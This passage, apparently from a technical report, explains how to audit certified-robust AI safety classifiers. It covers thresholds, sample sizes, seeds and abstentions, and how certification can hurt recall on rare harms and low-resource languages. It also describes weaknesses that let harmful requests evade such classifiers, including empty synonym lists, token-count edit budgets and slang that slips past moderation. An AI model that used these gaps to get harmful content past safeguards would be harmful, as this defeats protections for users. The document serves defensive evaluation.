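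Certified recall also falls, even though the second classifier has the highest possible certified accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is an average over all inputs, and 99% of them are benign. Raising the threshold certifies many more benign inputs but fewer of the rare harmful ones. The second classifier's certified accuracy is still only 0.05 points above that of a classifier that flags nothing.

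If the classes are equally common, q and both thresholds are zero, and robustness doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when the classes are not equally common, no classifier can have both the fewest ordinary errors and the fewest errors under attack, whatever its size or training data.

### Threshold losses and real losses

In this example, both classifiers rank inputs identically, by their position on the line between the centres, so the robust classifier is no worse at telling harmful inputs from benign ones. If the operator moves its threshold back to 1.15, clean recall returns to 80% and certified recall to 44%.

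An audit should therefore first compare classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. If one still has lower recall, it is worse at separating harmful from harmless inputs, and changing its threshold cannot fix that.

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical example with both kinds of loss. About 12% of inputs belong to a rare class and the rest to a common one. Each input has four strong features, which average 1 in the rare class and −1 in the common one, and 48 faint features, which average 0.5 and −0.5. An attacker can change every feature by 0.75, enough to reverse the faint ones, so the best robust classifier ignores them. The ordinary classifier recognises more than 99.9% of rare-class inputs, while the robust one recognises 50%.

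By their formulas, when both classifiers have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ordinary one still catches practically every rare input and the robust one catches 82%. Moving the threshold therefore recovers 32 of the 50 lost percentage points, but not the other 18.

Some loss of accuracy is likely in practice. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, studied attacks that change every feature by up to ε. For equally common classes with independent features, they proved that robustness causes no loss only if every informative feature separates the classes by the same amount, which they find unimaginable in practice. But they also proved that for small ε the loss is at most proportional to ε², so halving ε cuts this upper limit to a quarter.

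### The audit procedure

These results describe ideal classifiers on artificial data. For a real safety classifier, someone has to measure the loss:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with the same data, size and tuning effort as the certified one.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate that the service can tolerate, and set each classifier's threshold to meet it on benign texts that neither classifier has seen.
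3. Report clean recall, certified recall and the false-alarm rate for each group, along with the number of texts behind each figure.
4. Run both classifiers on the same harmful texts and count those that only one of them catches.
5. Repeat the training and the comparison with several random seeds.
6. Count every abstention and every failed attempt at a certificate.

A group can be a kind of harm, a language or a style of request, such as direct or disguised. If the service will use one threshold for everyone, the audit should too, because a separate threshold for each group would hide differences that users will experience.

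Image researchers have published results in this form. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports a smoothed classifier's clean and certified error for every class, and *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports the lowest and highest class accuracy. Both formats show the level of performance, which the group-gap measure used for toxic comments omits.

### A matched baseline

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained image classifiers with six certified-training methods under equal conditions, including equal schedules and careful tuning for every method. On handwritten digits, the best rival's lead over interval bound propagation (IBP) in certified accuracy was 0.15 percentage points, down from 0.52 in the published results. A poorly tuned ordinary safety classifier would distort an audit in the same way, making the accuracy loss from certification look smaller than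 it is.

Their results for CIFAR-10 photographs are an example of a matched comparison. All three classifiers have the same architecture, and each pixel value may change by up to 2/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | – | – |
| On attacked images | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Certified (MTL-IBP) | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |

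MTL-IBP, which mixes IBP with training on attacked images, lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points compared with ordinary training. Training on attacked images alone (the middle row) lowered it by less than three points and gave better measured resistance to attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The audit could include a model trained this way as a second baseline, so that a buyer can see how much accuracy is lost to making the classifier certifiable, separately from the loss due to resisting known attacks.

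### Setting the false-alarm rate

Some safety classifiers are language models that answer only "yes" or "no", so they have no obvious threshold to move. *TWGuard* (2026) solves this by using the probability the model assigns to the first token of its answer as a score. An auditor who moves the threshold of a certified classifier also has to recompute the certificates, because every margin changes.

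The auditor should then count the false alarms at that threshold instead of reading the rate off a fitted curve. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 published configurations of detectors for AI agents. Their false-alarm rates had come from interpolating between points on a curve, and direct counting changed 19 of them. For one configuration, the published rate was 50%, but the detector had flagged only 23 of 1,500 benign cases, or 1.5%.

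Measuring a low false alarm rate requires many benign texts. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 contains one false alarm on average. Even ten false alarms among 10,000 texts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 2, clean recall is 77% at a rate of 0.05% and 86% at 0.18%. Two identical classifiers could therefore appear to differ by nine points because of small errors in setting their thresholds.

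This uncertainty also appeared in a test of watermark detection. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 20 random splits of the data, and the rates on the held-out parts ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. An auditor can set the threshold on different splits in the same way and report the range of recall for each group.

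A threshold can also stop being valid after deployment. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied activation probes that flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would have missed the problem. In the nine cases of the first phase, resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts restored the intended rate without new labels. An operator whose classifier reads another model's activations should reset the threshold after every update of that model.

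### How many examples a group needs

Thapliyal's jailbreak detector missed one of 25 harassment requests, a miss rate of 4%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), would run from −4% to 12%, and a negative miss rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval runs from roughly 1% to 20%. If the detector had missed none of the 25, the usual interval would have zero width, but the Wilson interval would still extend up to 13%.

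*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small test sets. In its simulations with 100 examples, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper also advises analysing each subtask separately, so a large overall test set does not make the estimate for a small group reliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 examples, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for smaller samples.

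Comparing two classifiers takes more data than describing one. If each classifier is tested on its own sample, the number of harmful examples needed per classifier is about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A fall in recall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 examples per classifier. A fall from 90% to 70% takes only about 60, so an audit of a small group can reveal a collapse but not a moderate loss. In a review for medical researchers, Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give 435 per group for a comparison of 95% with 90%.

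Testing both classifiers on the same texts usually needs fewer examples, because texts on which they agree carry no information about the difference. If d is the share of texts on which they disagree, the number needed is about

n = 7.84 · d / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose the uncertified classifier alone catches 6% of a group's harmful texts and the certified one alone catches 1%. Then d is 7%, and about 220 texts are enough to detect the five-point fall. If the two classifiers made their errors independently, d would be 22% and 690 texts would be needed. Even then, testing both classifiers on the same 690 labelled texts would take about half as many texts as testing them on separate sets of 680 each.

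In the table, the ordinary classifier catches 180 of 200 harmful requests and the certified one catches 170. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls the standard test for this design, compares them using only the requests that one classifier catches and the other misses. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if certification had no effect, calculated with the mid-p version of the test, which Arawjo recommends.

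| Caught by both | Only by ordinary | Only by certified | By neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.07 |

Both rows show the same five-point loss, but the evidence for it is stronger in the first. An auditor who received only the two recalls could not tell the rows apart. The 14 or 20 requests that only the ordinary classifier catches are also worth reading, since they may share a topic or phrasing.

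Small paired tests remain unreliable. The smallest difference that *SudoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents with 45 paired scenarios, can reliably detect is about 18.5 to 42.4 percentage points, depending on how often the paired results disagree. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared two ways of choosing video frames for a question-answering model on 900 questions. The small difference between the two methods changed sign in 35.8% of random 200-question subsets.

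Testing many groups raises the risk of a false positive. If certification had no effect on any of 20 groups, an audit with independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The auditor can correct for the number of comparisons or confirm any surprising result on new texts. Counting variants of one request as separate examples also overstates the amount of evidence. Thirty harassment requests, each paraphrased ten ways, make 300 texts, but a classifier that misses one version of a request will probably miss others. Bowyer and colleagues found that for such clusters, only an interval that models the clustering was reliable at all sample sizes.

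### Random seeds and abstentions

Two ordinary classifiers can disagree simply because their training started from different random seeds. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) tested language models fine-tuned for content moderation and found that changing the seed could change the decision on about 30% of texts, which were unevenly distributed across the social groups that the content targeted. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tested more than a dozen language models on toxic text and found that differences between groups could vary more with the seed than accuracy did.

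A single pair of classifiers cannot show that certification caused a loss in a particular group, because results also vary with the random seed used in training. Suppose five ordinary classifiers catch between 84% and 92% of requests in one language. A certified classifier that catches 86% is within that range. If five certified classifiers catch between 70% and 76%, the seed is unlikely to explain the difference. The number of texts on which two ordinary classifiers disagree is also a useful baseline for the number on which a certified and an ordinary classifier disagree.

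Abstentions matter mainly for randomized smoothing, which can return no verdict when the vote is too close. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests in a group, the classifier flags 70, passes 10 and abstains on 20. Leaving out the abstentions gives a recall of 70/80, or 87.5%. If the service lets those 20 requests through, actual recall is 70%. If it blocks them, recall is 90%, but abstentions on benign requests then count as false alarms. Monti and colleagues address a similar problem in medical studies, insisting that the studies report any uncertain cases excluded from the calculation.

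If the verifier runs out of time on an input, that input has no certificate but still counts in the denominator of certified recall. For smoothing, the number of noisy copies of each input has to be the same for every group. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains that this number limits the radius that can be certified, so a group tested with fewer copies would look less robust than it is.

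### Common errors

Most mistakes in such an audit leave traces that a reader can check without access to the classifier.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Comparing at default thresholds | The classifiers have different false-alarm rates, or the report gives none |
| Setting the threshold on the test data | The false-alarm rate matches the target exactly, then misses it on new texts |
| Using a weak ordinary classifier | Its size, data or tuning differs, or it does worse than published classifiers of its kind |
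| Pooling all groups | Overall recall is close to that of the largest group, and no group sizes appear |
| Dividing certified inputs by flagged ones | "Certified recall" is higher than clean recall, which is impossible |
| Leaving out abstentions | Flagged and passed inputs add up to less than the test set |
| Testing only inputs that the ordinary classifier flags | The ordinary classifier's recall is exactly 100% |

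The last error overstates the accuracy lost to certification because it leaves out the harmful texts that only the certified classifier catches. Suppose the ordinary classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the certified one flags 700 of those 800 plus 60 others. The detection rate falls by four percentage points, from 80% to 76%, but measuring it on the 800 requests alone would show a drop of 12.5 points.

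## Rare harm categories

A safety classifier usually applies one label, "harmful", to many kinds of request, such as fraud, self-harm and help with weapons. If certified training lowers its accuracy mainly on the rare kinds, overall recall will barely change, and moving the threshold may not recover the lost accuracy.

No one appears to have measured how training for robustness affects a safety classifier's accuracy on rare harms. Studies of image classifiers show that such training reduces accuracy most on classes that are already hard to recognise, and that rare classes also do badly. The claim that safety classifiers would do badly on rare harms in the same way is an inference from those studies and from theory.

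A harm can be rare in traffic without being rare in the training data, because a developer can write thousands of training examples of a request that almost no user makes. Rarity in the training data affects what the classifier learns, while rarity in traffic mainly affects how long an operator takes to notice a failure.

### How smoothing shrinks small regions

Under randomized smoothing, an input in a small harmful region can lose its correct label because many of its noisy copies land outside the region and are classified as benign. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues analysed this effect in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*.

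Suppose a classifier reads a single number x and correctly labels it harmful if it lies between −1 and 1. The share of noisy copies that land in the harmful range is

p(x) = Φ((1 − x)/σ) − Φ((−1 − x)/σ),

where σ is the noise level and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The smoothed classifier flags x if p(x) is above one half.

| Noise level σ | Range that the smoothed classifier flags | Certified radius at x = 0 |
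|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | −0.74 to 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | nothing | none |

More noise shrinks the certified radii here and eventually removes the region, although it is meant to make the radii larger. This happens because of the region's shape. If every number above 0 were harmful, the boundary would stay at 0 and an input at 1 would have a certified radius of 1 at any noise level.

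With more dimensions, the noise in each coordinate adds up and moves the copies farther from the original input. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a round region of radius 1 disappears at a noise level of 0.65 in three dimensions and 0.14 in fifty. Real regions may also be wider in higher dimensions, which would offset this. But if all input values lie between 0 and 1, no region inside that range can receive a certificate at noise levels above 0.71 in any number of dimensions, and image researchers use levels of up to 1.

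Changing the threshold can undo the shrinkage of one region. In the example with σ = 1.5, flagging every input with more than 41% "harmful" votes restores the range from −1 to 1. But suppose a second harmful region, far from the first, extends only 0.3 to either side of its centre. Restoring that region requires a threshold of about 16%, which would widen the first region to the range from −2.5 to 2.5 and flag many benign inputs. The operator has to either miss the small region or accept false alarms around the large one.

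No one has tested whether rare harms form small regions. Requests for one toxin might form a small region among ordinary chemistry questions, but a rare category could also be scattered widely. Smoothing for text usually replaces or deletes words instead of adding Gaussian noise, so the formulas for Gaussian noise do not apply directly. However, the test on harmful memes described earlier showed a similar effect when the noise covered the whole text.

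### Unequal losses among equally common classes

Mohapatra and colleagues also measured accuracy for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They trained each network with the same level of noise that they later used for smoothing.

| Noise level σ | Worst class | Best class | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 |
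| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 |

Between the first and last rows of the table, the worst class ("cat" in both rows) lost 47 points and the best lost 21. All ten classes are equally common, so rarity cannot explain the difference. The average certified radius of correctly labelled images rose from 0.34 to 1.07, and a buyer who saw only that figure would think the classifier had improved.

Smoothing a network that was not trained with noise is far worse. Mohapatra and colleagues took an ordinary network whose class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96% and smoothed it at σ = 0.5. Accuracy fell to zero for more than three quarters of the classes, while one class reached 98%. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one helped at low noise, where accuracy on the worst class rose to 76%. At σ = 1.00, accuracy on the worst class was only 28% with ten copies and fell to 3% with fifty.

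Training on attacked images, which gives no certificates, has a similar effect. Xu, Liu and colleagues report these error rates on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in *To be Robust or to be Fair*:

| Class | Ordinary training | Training on attacked images | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 |
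| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Error rates rose by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.6 across all ten classes. The hard classes started with higher error rates, so multiplying them added more errors. If certified training tripled a safety classifier's miss rate for every harm, a 2% miss rate would rise to 6% and a 20% miss rate to 60%. Xu and colleagues also tested a smoothed classifier, which likewise had high error rates on cats and dogs and low ones on cars and ships.

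Their explanation is that inputs in a hard class are more spread out. Suppose benign inputs scatter around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and equally common harmful inputs scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The most accurate threshold is −0.34, which catches 88% of harmful inputs and flags 4.8% of benign ones. If an attacker can shift each input by 1, the threshold with the fewest errors under attack is 0.24. It catches 81% of unaltered harmful inputs and flags 1.3% of benign ones. The two classifiers differ only in their thresholds, so an operator could recover this loss by moving the threshold back to −0.34. Neither image study establishes how much of the measured loss comes from such a threshold shift.

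The same classes tend to be weak across different networks. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculated the average robustness of each class for 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. "Cat" was the weakest in 76% of them, which suggests that the weakness comes more from the images than from the training method. The paper also found larger gaps between classes in the more robust networks. Part of this trend may only reflect higher scores overall, because the paper measured each gap as the difference between the highest and lowest class scores, which doubles if every score doubles.

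There is less class-by-class evidence for IBP and Lipschitz-limited networks. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained a digit classifier with a method that, like IBP, bounds the worst-case scores. For each pair of digits, they recorded how often the proof failed to rule out an attack that turns one into the other. Their results show which digits lack certificates, but not how much clean accuracy each digit lost. The earlier study of toxic comments applied IBP but reported only the gaps between groups. No published study appears to compare clean accuracy class by class before and after IBP or Lipschitz training.

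### Classes that are rare in the training data

The closest image counterpart to a safety classifier is a skin cancer detector, which also has two labels, one rarer and worse to miss. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, trained such detectors with four existing smoothing methods and with their own, Margin-CS, which gives extra weight to missed cancers. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

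| Training method | Accuracy | Clean recall | Certified recall, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 3% |
| SmoothAdv | 82.6% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 6% |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 5% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% | 8% |

The reported figures imply that about 17% of the images showed cancer, so a detector that called every image benign would have been 83% accurate. SmoothMix nearly did this. Every method had roughly the same accuracy, but recall ranged from under 1% to 41%. The detectors' main failure was missing cancers. Certified recall was not far below clean recall, so most of the cancers they caught also had a certificate.

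Different thresholds explain only part of the variation in recall, because SmoothAdv raised more false alarms than MACER and still caught fewer cancers.

The study does not establish how much smoothing reduced recall. Xin and colleagues give a recall of 39.3% and a precision of 3.4% for an ordinary classifier, but these figures are impossible on a test set where 17% of the images show cancer. At that recall, precision would be about 7% even if the classifier flagged every benign image. The figures must contain an error or come from a different set of images.

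Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, compared robust and ordinary training on a version of CIFAR-10 cut down so that the most common class had 50 times as many training images as the rarest. Average accuracy on unattacked images was 77.2% with ordinary training and 62.3% with training on attacked images, and the rarest classes lost the most accuracy.

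They then corrected the scores without retraining, using

adjusted score = score − τ · ln(n),

where n is the number of training images in the class and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, the rarest class gains 3.9 points of score relative to the most common one. The best setting raised average accuracy to 74.3%, recovering 12 of the 15 lost percentage points. The loss that remains is probably larger than three points, because the same correction would also have helped the ordinary network.

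The correction also slightly raised accuracy under attack, from 28.2% to 30.5%. Another correction, which rescaled the scores, seemed to raise it from 29% to 39% under a common attack, but accuracy was 28% under a stronger set of attacks. A vendor's claim to have made rare classes more robust therefore needs to be supported by a certificate or a test against a strong attack.

The class-imbalance theorem described earlier also predicts lower clean recall for the rarer class, and *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) derives lower robustness for it. Both results assume that the data follow bell curves. When Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis for data with more extreme values, imbalance had a fundamentally different effect on the gap between classes.

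The imbalance in these studies is between labels. When a safety classifier has a single "harmful" label, some kinds of harm within that label are also rarer than others. Wu and colleagues' correction needs a separate score for each class, so it could not raise the score of one rare harm on such a classifier.

### Harms with only a few training examples

Some harms may appear only once or twice in the training data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that when data contain many rare subgroups, the most accurate model has to fit examples that resemble nothing else in the training set. General patterns are little help in classifying such a subgroup, so a model that does not fit the subgroup's only example may misclassify the whole subgroup.

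Subgroups that are each tiny can together make up a significant share of requests. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 training examples, and 2,000 subgroups each make up one in 10,000 requests. About 37% of these subgroups, or 736, will appear exactly once in the training data. Together they account for 7.4% of all requests, and the classifier has only one example of each to learn from.

Differential privacy limits how much a training procedure can depend on any single example. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose a classifier trained without the only example of a rare harm has a 10% chance of flagging that harm. Including the example can raise the chance to at most 27% if ε = 1. With ten examples, the permitted factor rises to e^10, which is no real restriction, so the limit mainly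 affects harms with very few examples.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports such unequal losses. One of its models, which classified gender from photographs, was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and differentially private training widened the gap.

Certified training limits how much a classifier's output can change when its input changes slightly, but not how much a single training example can influence the classifier. The distance-based classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues has a known Lipschitz constant, yet a single harmful training example can determine how it classifies every nearby input. Differential privacy does limit the influence of single examples, so the accuracy losses it causes are weak evidence about the losses from certification.

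The two limits have similar effects when a rare harmful example lies close to benign ones. Suppose the margin loss described earlier is used with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a target radius of 0.5, and one harmful example lies 0.4 from three identical benign examples. For all four to reach the target margin, the harmful score would have to be 0.5 and the benign scores −0.5, but scores at that distance can differ by at most 0.4.

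| Harmful score | Benign scores | Loss, harmful example | Loss, three benign examples | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (missed) | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 (caught) | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Training loss is therefore lower when the classifier misses the harmful example. With three harmful examples and one benign one, flagging the benign one would give the lower loss. If the distance were 1 or more, the lone harmful example would get its full margin. Rarity matters here only when a harm also resembles something common and benign, yet an ordinary network, with no limit on its Lipschitz constant, could tell the two apart.

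### Which harms ordinary classifiers already miss

If certified training lowers accuracy most where a classifier is already weak, the categories to check first are those where ordinary safety classifiers perform poorly. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several classifiers on 27 risk categories based on the European Union's AI Act and reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

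| Classifier | Lowest category | Average | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (Meta) | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.691 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.053 | 0.478 | 0.821 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 0.000 | 0.283 | 0.655 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.019 |

Readers cannot calculate recall from an F1 score alone. If Llama Guard 2 had raised no false alarms, its lowest and highest F1 scores would correspond to recall of 3% and 70%. Some scores may also be low because the vendor did not design its classifier around the categories of a European law.

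The average score more than tripled from the first version of Llama Guard to the second, but the score in one category fell from 0.089 to 0.053. Neither version has certificates, so certification did not cause the drop. An audit has to separate the effect of certification from changes like this, which an ordinary update can cause.

Classifiers can also be weak on important categories, such as medical harm. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, with almost no false alarms. A lower threshold might therefore catch many of the missed queries while keeping false alarms acceptable. If it did not, the classifier would be unable to tell these queries from benign ones, and certified training would probably make them even harder to distinguish.

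A category with very low recall can lose only a few percentage points. If recall on one harm falls from 6% to 2%, the drop is only four points, but the classifier now misses two thirds of the requests it used to catch. An audit should therefore report the relative drop in recall as well as the change in points.

A classifier with equal clean recall across subgroups can also protect them unequally against attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) constructs an example with two subgroups that a classifier labels perfectly. An attacker with a fixed budget can change the label on 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other, because the first lies closer to the decision boundary. With a second, equally accurate classifier, the attacker can change the label on 30% of each.

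Existing benchmarks often have too few examples of a rare harm to measure either clean or certified recall. Thapliyal's test of a jailbreak detector, for instance, contained only 25 harassment requests. A sample of 25 can reliably reveal only a fall in recall of about 31 points or more, by the formula for paired tests given earlier, even if the certified classifier catches nothing that the ordinary one misses. Detecting a five-point fall takes at least 157 requests of that kind. An operator worried about a particular rare harm will usually have to commission new test requests for it.

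## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text for training models. Ordinary safety classifiers already make more errors in many of these languages than in English. No published study appears to have certified a text or safety classifier in several languages, so the idea that certified training would widen this gap is an inference from how certificates treat synonyms, tokens and margins.

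### The gap before certification

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers on 600 prompts from English safety benchmarks, translated into seven Southeast Asian languages. It scores them by precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 100 is perfect. Scores averaged 5.7 points lower in these languages than in English, and were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Among models built as safety classifiers, the drop ranged from 2.8 points for ShieldGemma 9B to 15.5 for the smallest version of PolyGuard-Qwen.

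Scores were about 36 points lower on prompts that ask for content violating local customs than on the general prompts, whether the text was in English or a local language, so language is only part of the problem. Some of the drop may come from the measure, average precision, which falls when a test set contains fewer harmful prompts.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) tested models on about 1,000 prompts, half of them safe, in each of ten African languages. Nearly half of the specialised safety classifiers had an F1 score, averaged over both labels, of 53.1% or less, when random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other classifiers mostly flagged safe prompts. A general language model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%, so the task is feasible in these languages.

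Mixed-language text causes a different pattern of errors. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier on English and ran it on 3,017 posts in three versions. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human review.

| Version | Hateful posts allowed | Benign posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
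|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil–English mixture | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

Fewer hateful posts got through in Tamil only because the system left most decisions to human reviewers. A service without reviewers would have to block or allow the posts in question automatically, so its Tamil-speaking users would face many more wrongly blocked posts or many more hateful ones that got through.

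Mixing languages affects other classifiers differently. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on CSRT, whose prompts mix languages, and MultiJail, whose prompts each use one. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 0.56 on CSRT and 0.77 on MultiJail, while PolyGuard-Qwen scored 0.81 and 0.78. The paper's own benchmark covers 13 language settings, most of them high-resource. On its simplest prompts, Llama-Guard-3-8B had 34% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had 94% recall and a 27% false-alarm rate. These figures pool all the languages, so they don't show which ones the classifiers handle worst.

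There is less evidence on dialects. *LionGuard 2* (2025) shows a prompt with Singaporean slang and acronyms that gets past OpenAI's moderation service, but one example is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Some chat models show the opposite pattern and give unsafe answers most often in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found this in 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested in ten languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that models appeared safe in Yoruba largely because they failed to engage with the request. That explanation does not fit every case, since Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of the responses they checked from Grok, the model family in which the pattern was strongest.

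A classifier must label every input, even text in a language it cannot process. If it flags everything in that language, its clean and certified recall are both 100%, and the problem shows only in its false-alarm rate, which is also 100%.

### Empty and wrong synonym lists

*S-GBT* (2026), a certification method, allows an attacker to replace each word with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space or leave it unchanged. A word with no listed neighbours cannot be replaced. If two words in a sentence have five neighbours each and the rest have none, a certificate must cover 36 versions of the sentence, but if no word has any neighbours, it only has to cover the original.

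In the last case every verdict gets a certificate, and certified recall equals clean recall. A classifier could therefore appear most robust in the language with the worst synonym list, even though a speaker could evade it by using an everyday synonym missing from the list.

Such gaps are more likely in languages that build many forms from each word, because a list of dictionary forms will not match them all. Word lists for detecting toxicity have the same weakness. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), human evaluators had to check sentences that passed such lists for other forms of the listed words.

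A wrong synonym list can lower clean accuracy, while an empty one leaves it unchanged. Embeddings learned from little text may place words with different meanings close together. If the words for "medicine" and "poison" were neighbours, certified training would push the classifier to give the same verdict to "Which medicine should I give my father?" and "Which poison should I give my father?", and one of those verdicts would be wrong.

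Developers often have training data for only some of the languages they serve. *CREST* (2025) trains a safety classifier on translated examples in 13 high-resource languages and relies on similarities between languages to cover 100. If a developer added synonym swaps to the training examples in those 13 languages, the classifier might become more robust in the other 87, or it might only become less accurate in them. A buyer can ask for the average number of permitted replacements per word in each language and have speakers check a sample of the replacements.

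### Edit budgets in different languages

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, use more tokens for some languages than for others. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English for the same content with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and 4.5 times as many with the tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The highest ratio in its sample with GPT-4o's tokenizer was for Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, so script alone does not explain the difference. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a ratio of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

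These ratios affect any certificate that counts token edits. With the smoothing method in *CERT-ED*, for example, a certificate for three edits covers three tokens, however little text they contain.

The request "How do I open a locked car without the key?" has 11 tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. The Bengali version, "চাবি ছাড়া তালাবদ্ধ গাড়ি কীভাবে খুলব?", has six words. The table gives its estimated length in tokens, based on the average ratios above. The last column applies the earlier limit for deletion smoothing, pʳ > ½, where p is the deletion rate and r is the number of replaced tokens, assuming that the new word has as many tokens as the old one.

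| Version | Tokens | Tokens per word | Share of tokens that three edits can replace | Most text that can remain when certifying one replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11 | 1 | 27% | 50% |
| Bengali, ratio 1.56 | 17 | about 3 | 18% | 21% |
| Bengali, ratio 4.5 | 50 | about 8 | 6% | 8% |

In English, three token edits can replace three words. In Bengali, they can replace about one word at the lower ratio and less than half a word at the higher one. At the higher ratio, certifying against the replacement of a single word requires deleting all but about four of the 50 tokens in each noisy copy, which leaves about half a word. No classifier could reliably recognise the request from so little text. The extra tokens do not help the text tolerate more deletion, as greater length usually does, because they add no content.

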